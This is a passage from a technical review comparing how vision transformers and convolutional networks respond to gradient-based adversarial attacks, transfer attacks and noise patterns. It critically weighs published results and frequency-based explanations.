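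Ordinary transformers lack this resistance. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* (2023) likewise reports 100% success on a base-sized ViT at 8 levels, using a variant of PGD that relies on a diffusion model to make altered images look more natural. At the usual budgets of 8 and 16 levels, an undefended transformer is about as vulnerable to a strong white-box attack as an undefended convolutional network.

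### Early results on transfer between the two kinds of model

Mahmood and colleagues also measured how often a perturbation computed on one model fooled another. For each pair of models, they took 1,000 images that both labelled correctly, ran FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM, and reported the result for the attack that transferred best. The table shows one pair of models, at the same perturbation budgets as the white-box tests. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

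| Direction | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-M-R50 to ViT-L-16 | 5.7% | 15.5% | 11.8% |
| ViT-L-16 to BiT-M-R50 | 42.5% | 47.6% | 34.3% |

Perturbations generated on the transformer fooled the convolutional network about three to seven times as often as those generated on the convolutional network fooled the transformer. Transfer rates were generally higher between models of the same family, but between two BiT networks on ImageNet they were only 28.0% in one direction and 24.9% in the other.

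These low rates suggested a defence that combines a ViT with a BiT network, so that a perturbation has to fool both. Mahmood and colleagues devised an attack that defeats this defence by blending the two models' gradients, which requires access to both models' weights. However, they found the combination unusually robust against black-box attackers. The defence relies on perturbations not transferring between the two kinds of model, so later results on transfer are important for it.

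*On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports PGD results from two sizes of CvT, a transformer with some built-in convolutions. Perturbations generated on the smaller CvT fooled four convolutional networks at rates of 20.4% to 26.0% and five other transformers at rates of 8.2% to 46.2%. ViT-L had the lowest rate of all nine, so sharing self-attention with the surrogate model doesn't by itself make a target easy to fool.

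The paper's own method treats one transformer as several surrogates by attaching a classifier after each block, so the attack has to fool the shallow parts of the network as well as the whole. With an additional step that refines the tokens before classification, success rates on the four convolutional networks rose modestly, to between 23.2% and 31.3%.

When attacks are transferred from convolutional networks to transformers, success depends heavily on the target transformer. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* (2023) introduces an attack called BF-FGSM and uses MI-FGSM as a baseline. MI-FGSM perturbations from four convolutional surrogates had success rates between 11.6% and 48.2% on ten transformers. The average over the ten varied little between surrogates, from 26.9% to 30.2%. But the success rate on the hardest transformer stayed below 13% with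 every surrogate, while the rate on the easiest was always above 40%. Testing only one transformer could therefore have made the same attack look weak or fairly strong.

Token gradient regularization (TGR), another attack from 2023, uses a transformer as its surrogate. TGR scales down the gradient during backpropagation and removes the most extreme values, which might otherwise make the perturbation too specific to the surrogate. In tests reported in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025), TGR with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate fooled that model on 99.4% of images, five other transformers on 30.6–66.3%, and four undefended convolutional networks on 19.7–37.3%.

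TGR has much higher success rates in the later benchmark by Wang and colleagues. On Inception v3, which both studies tested, TGR reached 61.4% in the benchmark and 37.3% in the 2025 paper. Images that the model misclassified even without an attack inflate the benchmark's figure, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. The weakest basic attack in the benchmark had an evasion rate of 17.7% on Inception v3, so the error rate without an attack is roughly that or lower. Even if it were 17.7%, TGR's success rate would still be about 53% after excluding those errors. Differences in the images, their size or the trained weights must account for much of the remaining gap, so neither figure is a general transfer rate for TGR.

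### The strongest recent transfer attacks

The 2021 and 2023 rates are now mainly of historical interest. Wang and colleagues tested over a hundred transfer attacks, most of them using 1,000 ImageNet images, ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a perturbation budget of 16 levels and ten iterations. The table gives evasion rates for three basic attacks and two of the strongest newer ones. PiT is a transformer that shrinks its grid of tokens by pooling, and Visformer mixes convolutions with self-attention.

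| Attack from ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 14.1% | 18.7% | 19.4% |
| I-FGSM | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 11.7% | 14.4% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 22.5% | 26.2% | 28.1% |
| MEF | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 80.8% | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 95.3% | 97.1% | 96.3% |

The transformers were clearly harder to fool with the basic attacks than the convolutional networks, even if clean errors account for as much of the difference as they plausibly could. VGG-16's evasion rate under I-FGSM was 36.5%, and its clean error can't be much higher than that, so MI-FGSM's success rate on VGG-16 was at least about 34%. On ViT, MI-FGSM's success rate was at most 14.5%, and perhaps only half that.

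The newer attacks remove most of this gap. MEF looks for perturbations in flat regions of the surrogate's loss, where the loss stays high even if the picture changes a little. OPS computes gradients on many randomly perturbed and transformed versions of the picture. With the same surrogate and budget, OPS had an evasion rate of 90.6% on ViT, about six times that of MI-FGSM. ViT's mistakes on unaltered pictures barely affect this result, since its error rate on them is at most about 7.5%.

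OPS, the most effective transfer attack in the benchmark, uses random noise. As in PGD, the noise varies the points at which the attack computes the gradient, rather than fooling the target directly.

Part of the advantage of OPS may come from extra computation. The benchmark fixes the number of iterations but not the number of gradients per iteration. Many of the newer methods average over a large number of altered copies, while MI-FGSM needs only ten gradients per image in this benchmark. An attacker working on a surrogate may accept the extra computation, but the table doesn't show which method is most effective per gradient.

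Using more surrogates also helps attacks transfer from convolutional networks to transformers. When Wang and colleagues ran the basic attack on four convolutional networks at once, its evasion rate rose from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin. These rates are still far below those of OPS with a single surrogate.

Attacks transferred from a transformer to convolutional networks have also improved. With ViT as the surrogate, TGR had evasion rates of 57.9% on ResNet-50 and 80.3% on VGG-16. LL2S, which varies the surrogate's attention and tokens during the attack, reached 76.8% on ResNet-50 and 90.1% on VGG-16. Both attacks fooled VGG-16 more often than they fooled PiT, even though PiT is a transformer like the surrogate.

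Targeted attacks can also transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, though less reliably. After 300 iterations on a ResNet-50 surrogate, an attack called L2T made ViT return the chosen label for 41.5% of images and Swin for 84.3%. L2T learns which combination of image transformations to use at each iteration. Another method, SU, succeeded on every image against the ResNet-50 surrogate but on only 0.9% against ViT.

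Low transfer between the two kinds of model is therefore a property of the basic attacks and can't be assumed to last. This weakens the case for the mixed defence of 2021, at least against an attacker who uses a method like OPS. But the benchmark didn't attack that defence directly, and fooling both models on the same image is harder than fooling either one.

### Noise on transformers

There is much less evidence on noise. Akkaya and colleagues provide a second set of measurements for Gaussian noise, on a version of ImageNet-100 with common corruptions at five levels of severity. The table shows the accuracy of DeiT-S, which scored 80.9% on clean images.

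| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 74.3% | 69.1% | 57.2% | 38.3% | 16.1% |
| Shot noise | 74.2% | 67.6% | 55.4% | 32.7% | 18.4% |
| Impulse noise | 71.8% | 63.8% | 55.8% | 35.0% | 15.8% |
| Fog | 68.0% | 62.4% | 53.5% | 49.4% | 38.3% |

At level 5, Gaussian noise fooled the transformer on about 80% of the images it had labelled correctly, but noise that heavy is obvious to anyone. These images test whether a model copes with bad pictures, and they are weak evidence of how it would handle an attacker who has to stay within 8 or 16 levels.

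Comparing the results for DeiT-S with those for a convolutional network gives only a rough idea of which kind of model handles noise better. In tests by Co and colleagues, random-sign noise of 16 levels fooled Inception v3 on about 6% of images. The Gaussian noise that fooled DeiT-S on 7.5% was about 1.6 times as long. The transformer may be more robust, but it also chose among only 100 classes, compared with 1,000 for Inception v3, and with fewer classes there are fewer wrong labels close by. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* cites evidence from corrupted images that also favors transformers, but an average over many corruptions can't show which kind of model is more robust to random noise at a fixed budget.

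One study compared two more closely matched models. The FDT that processes all patches differs from DeiT-S only in its small convolutions, which add less than 1% to the number of weights. Its clean accuracy was 84.5%, and Gaussian noise fooled it on 5.1% of correctly labelled images, compared with 7.5% for DeiT-S. Its average accuracy over all the corruptions was 62.9%, compared with 56.0% for DeiT-S. Adding convolutions to a transformer therefore made it slightly more robust to noise in this experiment. Both models rely on self-attention, so the result can't be used to rank transformers against fully convolutional networks.

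For procedural noise, even this indirect evidence is missing. Co and colleagues attacked only convolutional networks with Perlin and Gabor noise, and Yan and colleagues did the same with Simplex and Worley noise. There is no known test of Perlin noise on a vision transformer. Fog is the nearest substitute in the corruption tests, but it makes a large, soft change to the whole picture, while Perlin noise adds fine bands that change each pixel by at most 16 levels.

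We therefore can't assume that the median Perlin pattern's 46% success rate on Inception v3 would hold for ViT or Swin. A much lower rate could still matter to an attacker. On ViT, the basic transfer attacks from ResNet-50 had evasion rates of 7.5% to 14.5%, so a single Perlin pattern would only have to fool about one image in seven to match the highest of these rates. Testing this would take little effort, since Perlin noise is simple to implement, which is partly why Co and colleagues chose it.

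### Seven attacks on medical images

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, April 2026) reports tests of four convolutional networks and three transformers on four collections of medical images (tissue samples, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays), using seven attacks and five budgets from 2 to 32 levels. A second 2026 preprint has the same full title and abstract, so it reports the same experiment and not a replication.

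The seven attacks are all gradient-based: FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD, MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM, a variant of MI-FGSM that averages gradients from nearby points, and an ensemble attack that combines gradients from several models. The transfer tests stay within each family, from one convolutional network to another or from one transformer to another. The study therefore has no results for plain noise or for transfer between the two kinds of model.

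Curl and colleagues report higher attack success rates for transformers than for convolutional networks on every dataset. Averaged over attacks and budgets, white-box rates were at least 99.5% for transformers and between 79.6% and 99.5% for convolutional networks. Transfer rates were 84.5–100% for transformers and 52.8–95.4% for convolutional networks. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that transformers are more vulnerable and that a perturbation made for one transformer almost always works on another.

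Much of what the study counts as success may result from the models' lack of training on medical images rather than from the attack. All seven models had trained on ImageNet photographs, and the researchers didn't retrain them on the medical images. They counted every image misclassified after the attack as a success, which makes the figure an evasion rate, and they don't report the error rate on unattacked images. Random guessing among the nine tissue types would be wrong 89% of the time without any attack.

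The effect of the budget supports this suspicion. As the budget grew sixteenfold, from 2 to 32 levels, the transfer rate rose only from 75.5% to 79.0% for convolutional networks and stayed between 91.4% and 92.8% for transformers. On models that have learned their task, the rate usually rises steeply over such a range. In the digit tests by Hummel and colleagues, for example, PGD's success rate rose from 1% to over 99% as the budget grew fifteenfold.

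The paper's main conclusion is that success rate has almost no correlation with the size or visibility of a perturbation, and that evaluators should report several measures. The recommendation is sensible, but we would expect the lack of correlation if most errors existed before the attack. Curl and colleagues also found a perfect inverse rank correlation between PSNR and ℓ2 length, which follows from the definition of PSNR.

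The ensemble attack had a transfer rate of 92.3%, compared with about 81% for each of the other attacks, but it may not have been a true transfer attack. It combines the gradients of all the surrogates in a family, and the targets come from that same family. If the target was one of those surrogates, as the description suggests, the attacker had access to its gradients.

Comparisons between attacks on the same models are safer, because the errors on clean images are the same for each attack. In the white-box tests, FGSM had an average success rate of 91.5%, while the five iterative attacks on single models reached at least 97.7%. The six attacks that used one surrogate transferred almost equally well, at 80.5% to 81.4%. Momentum brought no visible benefit, but the models probably misclassified so many clean images that a benefit would have been hard to detect.

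## Which properties of a model favour which attack

Basic gradient attacks transfer poorly from convolutional networks to transformers, and faint stripes fool convolutional networks far more often than unstructured noise of the same size. Researchers often explain both results by spatial frequency, which is how often a pattern repeats over a given distance. On this explanation, an attack should do well when its perturbation contains the frequencies that the model responds to strongly.

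In a picture 224 pixels wide, stripes that repeat every 56 pixels complete four cycles, which is a low frequency. Stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next complete 112 cycles, the highest frequency the pixel grid can represent. The Fourier transform breaks any picture or perturbation into waves of different frequencies and directions. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). The magnitudes together form the spectrum.

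### Why frequency matters to an attacker

A linear classifier shows how the spectrum of a perturbation affects its success. Let ŵ(f) be the Fourier transform of the classifier's weights and P(f) the average power of the noise at frequency f. If the noise has the same statistics everywhere in the picture, it typically shifts the score by

√(Σ |ŵ(f)|² P(f)), summed over all frequencies f.

Noise is therefore most effective when its power is concentrated at the frequencies where the weights are large. Suppose 1% of the frequencies hold 20% of the weights' total power. Noise confined to that 1% has a hundred times as much power there as white noise of the same length, so it shifts the score √(100 × 0.20), or about 4.5, times as far. Noise confined to a different 1% that held only 0.1% of the weights' power would shift the score about a third as far as white noise does.

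Even if all the weights' power lay in that 1%, the noise would gain only a factor of ten over white noise, compared with about 310 for FGSM on a picture of this size. A gradient attack matches both the frequencies that a model responds to and their phases. Noise can match the frequencies, but its phases are random, so its waves partly cancel each other's effects on the score.

In a neural network, the input gradient takes the place of the weights. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, use the Fourier transform of the input gradient to measure which frequencies a model is sensitive to. They found that these frequencies depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture, so a difference between two models can be attributed to architecture alone only if they share a dataset and training method.

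### The spectra of the perturbations

Gaussian noise and random-sign noise both have equal average power at every frequency, because their pixel values are independent. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies.

In Gabor noise, a kernel with stripe spacing λ has its energy around a frequency of 1/λ cycles per pixel, and σ sets how far the energy spreads from that frequency. For example, stripes 8 pixels apart complete 28 cycles across an image 224 pixels wide. Adding more stripe directions spreads the energy around a ring at the same frequency.

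A single Perlin noise pattern covers a range of frequencies, because its bands are narrow where the underlying noise changes quickly and wide where it changes slowly.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) computed PGD perturbations on an ordinary convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and found that they were spread evenly across all frequencies. They were high-frequency only in comparison with natural images, so the reputation of gradient perturbations for being high-frequency is only partly deserved. Since PGD perturbations and white noise had roughly the same spectrum on this network, the phases must account for most of the difference in their success.

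The attack itself adds some of the high frequencies. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that taking the sign of a gradient moves some low-frequency information into high frequencies, just as it turns a smooth wave into a square one with sharp edges. FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM all apply the sign function, so their perturbations look finer-grained than the gradients they are computed from.

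*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) uses this fine grain to detect attacks. Its detector computes, roughly, the total squared difference between neighbouring pixels divided by the total squared pixel value. At ε = 16 on the 0–255 scale, an FGSM attack on the small convolutional network SqueezeNet raised this ratio to 4.1–5.0 times its clean value, and PGD raised it to 1.9–2.2 times. A smooth wave of the same height changed it by at most about 1%.

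PGD has the smaller effect because many of its pixel changes are smaller than ε. These results come from a single photograph of peppers, so they demonstrate the method without showing how often it works. Corbino didn't test random-sign noise, which should also raise the ratio because it is just as fine-grained. The detector can therefore distinguish rough perturbations from smooth ones, but probably not a gradient attack from noise.

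Yin and colleagues added waves of different frequencies to test images, one at a time, to find out which did the most damage. Ordinary networks for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, some waves reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76% to below 30% while changing pixel values by about 18 levels (root mean square).

Such a wave is an extreme case of Gabor noise, with stripes in one direction that never fade, so this is good evidence that regular patterns can fool a network because it is sensitive to particular frequencies. But the waves' crests reach about 25 levels, which makes them stronger than the patterns Co and colleagues used. The experiment also doesn't explain why wider stripes made better Gabor noise while thinner bands made better Perlin noise.

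### The frequency argument, premise by premise

The usual explanation for poor transfer to transformers runs as follows:

1. Self-attention damps high frequencies, while convolution amplifies them.
2. Perturbations computed on convolutional networks are mostly high-frequency.
3. Transformers therefore damp these perturbations, so the attacks transfer poorly.

The best evidence for the contrast between self-attention and convolution comes from *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (Park and Kim, 2022), which measured the frequency content of feature maps in ResNet and ViT. Self-attention layers nearly always reduced high frequencies, except early in the network, where they increased them. The feed-forward layers in between also increased them, but ViT as a whole tended to reduce high frequencies while ResNet amplified them.

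Self-attention has this effect because its weights are positive and sum to one, so each output is an average. Suppose two neighbouring tokens have values of 6 and 4, and each gives a weight of 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to the other. Their new values are 5.2 and 4.8. The average stays at 5, but the difference shrinks from 2 to 0.4. A convolutional filter can have negative weights, and one that subtracts neighbouring values removes their average and keeps their difference.

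*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. It argues that self-attention blocks can act only as low-pass filters, which favour low frequencies over high ones. In this analysis, skip connections and feed-forward layers slow the loss of detail but amplify all frequencies equally. Park and Kim, however, measured feed-forward layers in their ViT that favoured high frequencies. The paper's analysis relies on upper bounds, so trained layers can behave differently.

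Park and Kim also tested random noise in one narrow frequency band at a time. ResNet was vulnerable to high-frequency noise and ViT to low-frequency noise. They trained their networks with the same strong augmentation, so differences in training recipe probably don't explain this. But self-attention isn't the only architectural difference, and they mainly used ResNet-50 and a very small ViT.

Tests on filtered pictures support this. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) reports that ViT-B classified pictures containing only low frequencies better than a ResNet did, but handled high-frequency content less well than convolutional networks. Swin and two other modified transformers handled high frequencies better than ViT-B. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) found that convolutional networks depend more than ViTs on high-frequency texture.

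The claim that perturbations from convolutional networks are high-frequency has much weaker support. Maiya and colleagues found that it holds for ordinary networks trained on CIFAR-10, but that perturbations from those trained on ImageNet or TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, acted mainly at low to middle frequencies. The result was similar for other architectures and image sizes.

Datasets differ in how much of their useful information lies at low frequencies. When Maiya and colleagues removed 90% of the components in the lowest quarter of the spectrum during training, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. A network that relies on low frequencies to classify images is also vulnerable to low-frequency attacks.

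*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) supports the view that the dataset matters, but finds that the model's own frequency bias does too. In its tests, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models were sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while TinyImageNet models were much more vulnerable to low ones. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) calls the earlier findings contradictory because some studies located the weakness at high frequencies while others attacked successfully at low ones. Differences between datasets could explain much of this disagreement.

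Most of the transfer rates between convolutional networks and transformers come from ImageNet, where the claim about high-frequency perturbations is most doubtful. Poor transfer also doesn't require a difference in frequency. Mahmood and colleagues found low transfer between two BiT networks, which are both convolutional. OPS showed that perturbations computed on a ResNet-50 can fool ViT most of the time. The frequency argument therefore explains at most part of why basic transfer attacks are weak.

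### Attacks aimed at particular frequencies

FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM all change pixel values directly. If these changes happen to suit convolutional networks, comparing models with them could make transformers look more robust than they are. Kim, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, tested this possibility with three white-box attacks that use the same optimiser. One changes the pixel values, one the magnitudes of the picture's waves, and one their phases. Each attack minimises

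λ · ‖x′ − x‖ − L(x′, y),

where x′ is the altered picture and the norm is ℓ2. A larger λ keeps the change smaller. The researchers ran up to 1,000 iterations at each of eight values of λ and plotted success against PSNR, so the comparison covers a wide range of perturbation sizes.

With a large enough perturbation, every attack fooled every model almost every time. With smaller perturbations, the pixel attack was strongest on ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, while the phase attack was strongest on the ViTs and Swin-B. The transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to the pixel attack but more vulnerable to the phase and magnitude attacks. This ordering held where success rates were fairly high but changed at very small perturbations.

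The phase attack mainly changed high frequencies on ResNet-50 and low frequencies on the transformers. Kim and colleagues then restricted the attack to one part of the spectrum. Using only high frequencies was the least effective choice on ViT-B, as expected from the frequency argument, but it worked better than using the whole spectrum on ResNet-50.

The ResNet-50 result shows that the optimiser missed stronger perturbations. An attack that can change any frequency could make the same changes as the restricted attack, so its best possible result can't be worse. The rankings therefore depend on how easily this optimiser handles phases or pixels, as well as on the models' weaknesses.

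Kim and colleagues offer another explanation besides frequency. As they gradually increased the size of a pixel perturbation, the internal features of ViT-B and Swin-B changed direction sharply. Under a phase perturbation, the features moved in a much straighter line, which may make it easier to push them towards an error.

They also combined the magnitudes of one picture with the phases of another. ViT-B assigned 33.9% of these hybrids to the class of the picture that supplied the phases, and ResNet-50 assigned 2.0%. The models assigned only 0.3% and 0.1% to the class of the picture that supplied the magnitudes. ViT-B therefore relies much more than ResNet-50 does on phase, which determines where edges and shapes appear.

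The COGO attack, introduced in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization*, applies the frequency argument to transfer. It assumes that transformers trained on the same data all rely on low and middle frequencies, so a perturbation based on those should work on many of them. Before computing each gradient on the surrogate transformer, it changes the picture as follows:

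1. Add Gaussian noise to the current picture and convert it to frequencies.
2. Multiply each frequency component by 1 + γE, where E is the component's normalised magnitude.
3. Apply a random mask, convert the result back to pixels and pass it to the surrogate.

If E runs from 0 to 1 and γ = 1, the strongest component doubles, while one with a tenth of its magnitude grows by 10%. The strongest components of natural images are at low frequencies, so those grow the most, but the attack doesn't confine the perturbation to low frequencies.

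Convolutional networks also seem to rely on these frequencies, because the frequency step helped about as much against them as against transformers. At ε = 8, it raised average success from 46.6% to 72.6% on transformers and from 30.5% to 56.2% on convolutional networks. It also raised success on adversarially trained convolutional networks from 9.8% to 32.2%.

COGO therefore shows that the step improves transfer, but not that it exploits a weakness specific to transformers. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet may depend on low and middle frequencies too, as Maiya and colleagues found. Alternatively, the noise and the random mask may help by varying the picture, much as the random transformations in OPS do. Testing the step with the same noise and mask but without changing the frequencies would separate these effects.

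### Local filters and reliance on texture

A small filter can't distinguish low frequencies well. Across three pixels, a wave that repeats every 100 pixels looks almost constant, but fine stripes change a great deal, so a small filter can respond to them strongly. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) argues that this makes convolutional networks learn high-frequency features, which gradient attacks then exploit.

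The idea was tested on CIFAR-10 networks that differed in only a few respects. Some had small convolutional filters, some had filters as wide as the image, and some had small filters with separate weights at every position, which made them local but not convolutional. Only the small filters with shared weights produced a strong high-frequency bias. Across filter widths from 3 to 32 pixels, smaller filters gave more high-frequency energy in the learned features, and adding layers increased the difference.

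In another experiment, Ortega Caro and colleagues hid a faint signal of the picture's class in every training and test picture. The table shows the test accuracy of linear networks with three hidden layers. Without the signal, such networks are right about 35–41% of the time.

| Network | Middle-frequency signal | High-frequency signal |
|---|---|---|
| Small shared filters | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| Small filters, not shared | 47.4% | 54.7% |
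| Full-width shared filters | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| Fully connected | 46.4% | 41.2% |

All four networks learned to use a low-frequency signal perfectly, but only the one with small shared filters made full use of the higher-frequency signals. This is strong evidence that local convolution changes which features a network learns. The data also matter, because the bias did not appear on MNIST, whose digits contain little useful high-frequency information.

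The bias towards local filters changed the spectrum of the perturbations but not how often they succeeded. PGD fooled each of the 18 networks, with or without convolutions, on at least 99.7% of pictures. Local filters therefore don't explain why white-box attacks succeed, though they might affect which perturbations transfer between networks.

The evidence on patterned noise is indirect because the experiments used gradient perturbations and hidden signals. The results make it plausible that fine stripes disturb a network with small shared filters more than one without them, which fits Co and colleagues' idea that their patterns excite early filters. Isolating the filters' effect on vulnerability to patterned noise would require testing these matched networks on images with the same Perlin and Gabor patterns.

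Reliance on texture is a related explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker. Park and Kim associate low frequencies with shape and high frequencies with texture, and infer from their noise test that convolution favours texture and self-attention favours shape. A network might use fine detail because it can help classify images. Yin and colleagues trained and tested a model on ImageNet pictures with only their high frequencies left, and it was still over 50% accurate, although people could barely see anything in the pictures.

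Frequency only roughly measures texture, because a texture can be coarse and an object's outline contains high frequencies. A controlled test would train one architecture twice, once in a way that discourages the use of texture, and attack both versions with the same patterns. Neither Park and Kim nor Co and colleagues did this, so their results don't show whether relying on texture causes the weakness.

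### Patches and attention

A vision transformer first multiplies every image patch by the same matrix, which is equivalent to a convolution whose filter moves one whole patch at a time. A smaller patch then acts like a smaller filter, so it should produce a higher-frequency perturbation.

Ortega Caro and colleagues confirmed this on CIFAR-10 with three ViTs, which used patches of 2 by 2, 4 by 4 and 8 by 8 pixels. Smaller patches gave higher-frequency PGD perturbations, but all three ViTs gave lower-frequency ones than a ResNet-18 of about the same accuracy. Giving each patch position its own matrix lowered the frequencies further for every patch size.

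These comparisons isolate the effects of patch size and weight sharing well, at least for small images. They don't show that changing either makes a transformer safer, because PGD still succeeded close to 100% of the time. The ResNet comparison is less well controlled, since ResNet-18 and ViT differ in much more than how they divide the image.

Patches could also make transformers respond differently to patterned and unstructured noise. The frequencies that self-attention damps are differences between tokens, not detail within a patch. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, stripes that repeat every four pixels look the same in every patch, so they add the same amount to every token, and averaging the tokens doesn't remove it. Fine random noise differs from patch to patch, so averaging can remove much of it.

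If this reasoning is right, a ViT could resist fine random noise and still be vulnerable to fine regular stripes, especially when the stripe spacing divides evenly into the patch width. Park and Kim's test doesn't cover that case, because the noise within each band was random. The prediction depends on whether the first layer's learned matrix responds to the stripes. A simple test would be to vary the stripe spacing around 4, 8 and 16 pixels and look for peaks in the success rate.

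The effect of self-attention itself is harder to isolate, because it connects distant parts of the picture, averages tokens and chooses its weights according to the picture, and any of these could affect robustness. Park and Kim replaced some convolutional blocks in a ResNet-50 with self-attention, and the resulting network was more accurate and more robust to common corruptions on CIFAR-100 than the convolutional networks they compared it with. This is good evidence that adding self-attention can help against ordinary image damage, but we can infer little from it about noise at a fixed budget or gradient attacks.

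### Training data, augmentation and recipe

Transformers and convolutional networks are often trained differently, which could produce the differences that researchers attribute to architecture. In Kim and colleagues' main comparison, the ResNets were trained only on standard ImageNet, while most of the transformers were first trained on a larger dataset. Kim and colleagues saw similar trends in a supplementary test of models trained on the same data, so the size of the training set doesn't seem to explain the main result. Augmentation and other training settings could still have differed between the models.

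According to Kim and colleagues, *Are Transformers More Robust than CNNs?* (Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared transformers and CNNs under a common training setup and concluded that their adversarial robustness was similar. This result fits the near-total success of white-box PGD on undefended models of both kinds, and suggests that differences in training caused at least part of the advantage that some earlier studies reported for transformers.

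Augmentation during training has a large effect on a model's robustness to noise. Yin and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 architecture with and without AutoAugment, which applies a learned mixture of image transformations. Their version didn't include Gaussian noise, yet it raised accuracy on ImageNet pictures with Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 58.0%, averaged over five levels of severity. The noise's success rate as an attack fell correspondingly from about 41% to 25%. Standard training for DeiT also uses strong augmentation, so a DeiT model could easily be more robust to noise than a ResNet trained without it, even if self-attention contributes nothing.

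Distillation can change which gradient attack works best. Kim and colleagues tested a DeiT-S that had learned from a convolutional teacher, and it was vulnerable to the pixel attack, like the ResNets. A version trained without the teacher was more vulnerable to the phase attack, like the other transformers. The two models have nearly the same architecture, so this is fairly direct evidence that training can change a model's weaknesses, though it comes from only one pair.

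COGO's baseline results also show that training affects transfer. DeiT-B has essentially the same architecture as ViT-B/16 but a different training recipe. With MI-FGSM at ε = 8, perturbations computed on ViT-B/16 fooled a ResNet-101 on 16.0% of pictures, while those computed on DeiT-B fooled it on 31.5%, nearly twice as many. On three Inception networks, the rates were 24.8–30.9% from ViT-B/16 and 30.1–40.2% from DeiT-B. The tests don't show whether distillation, augmentation or the training data caused the difference.

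But training can't explain everything. Park and Kim trained both kinds of model with the same recipe and still found opposite weaknesses to noise, and Ortega Caro and colleagues changed the spectrum of the perturbation by altering filters and patches on a single dataset. The results are compatible if architecture mainly affects which frequencies a model is weak to, while training strongly affects both those frequencies and how weak the model is.

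### How adversarial training shifts the weakness

Adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to much of the fine detail that ordinary gradient attacks exploit. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues found that it greatly improved resistance to high-frequency waves but slightly reduced resistance to the lowest-frequency ones. PGD perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network also shifted to lower frequencies, and their spectrum resembled that of natural images. Training with Gaussian noise changed the model's sensitivity in much the same way.

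The new weakness to low-frequency noise is real but may matter little at ordinary attack budgets. When Yin and colleagues added noise only at the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two. But this noise changed pixel values by about 64 levels on average (root mean square), four times the usual limit of 16. The difference in noise size may explain why the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network tested by Yan and colleagues resisted all their patterns at about 12 levels.

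Gradient attacks can exploit low frequencies with smaller perturbations, because they also choose the phases. Maiya and colleagues cite work by Sharma and colleagues (2019) in which low-frequency gradient attacks often succeeded against adversarially defended models. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) cites several studies that found the same weakness to low frequencies after adversarial training.

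Adversarial training can move a model's weakness from high to low frequencies, but not on every dataset. Maiya and colleagues attacked ordinary and adversarially trained models one frequency at a time. On CIFAR-10, high frequencies worked better against the ordinary model and low frequencies against the adversarially trained one. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, the weakness was already towards the low end. Adversarial training improved robustness across the whole spectrum there, but the order of the frequencies by how well attacks worked stayed much the same.

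Training on low frequencies can repair some of this weakness. Maiya and colleagues trained models against perturbations confined to one frequency band, and each model resisted attacks in its own band, even when that was the lowest. This result is compatible with earlier findings by Yin and colleagues, although Maiya and colleagues present it as contradicting a claim in that work. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Resistance to a frequency band evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to every pattern in it, perhaps because fog has structure that random noise lacks.

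These results suggest that coarse noise patterns work better than fine ones against adversarially trained models, which fits Co and colleagues' results for ensemble adversarial training. On a strongly defended model, though, even the best noise pattern may have little effect, and a gradient attack that can use low frequencies remains the more serious threat.

### Predicted effects and evidence

The predictions for gradient attacks assume white-box access unless the table mentions transfer. Those for noise concern a single pattern, submitted without queries.

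| Factor | Predicted effect on noise attacks | Predicted effect on gradient attacks | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shared filters | Fine stripes and bands succeed more often | Perturbations contain more high frequencies; PGD success stays near 100% | Strong for the spectrum on CIFAR-10; indirect for noise |
| Reliance on texture | Repeating textures succeed more often | Perturbations may target fine detail | Weak; inferred from filtered pictures and band-limited noise |
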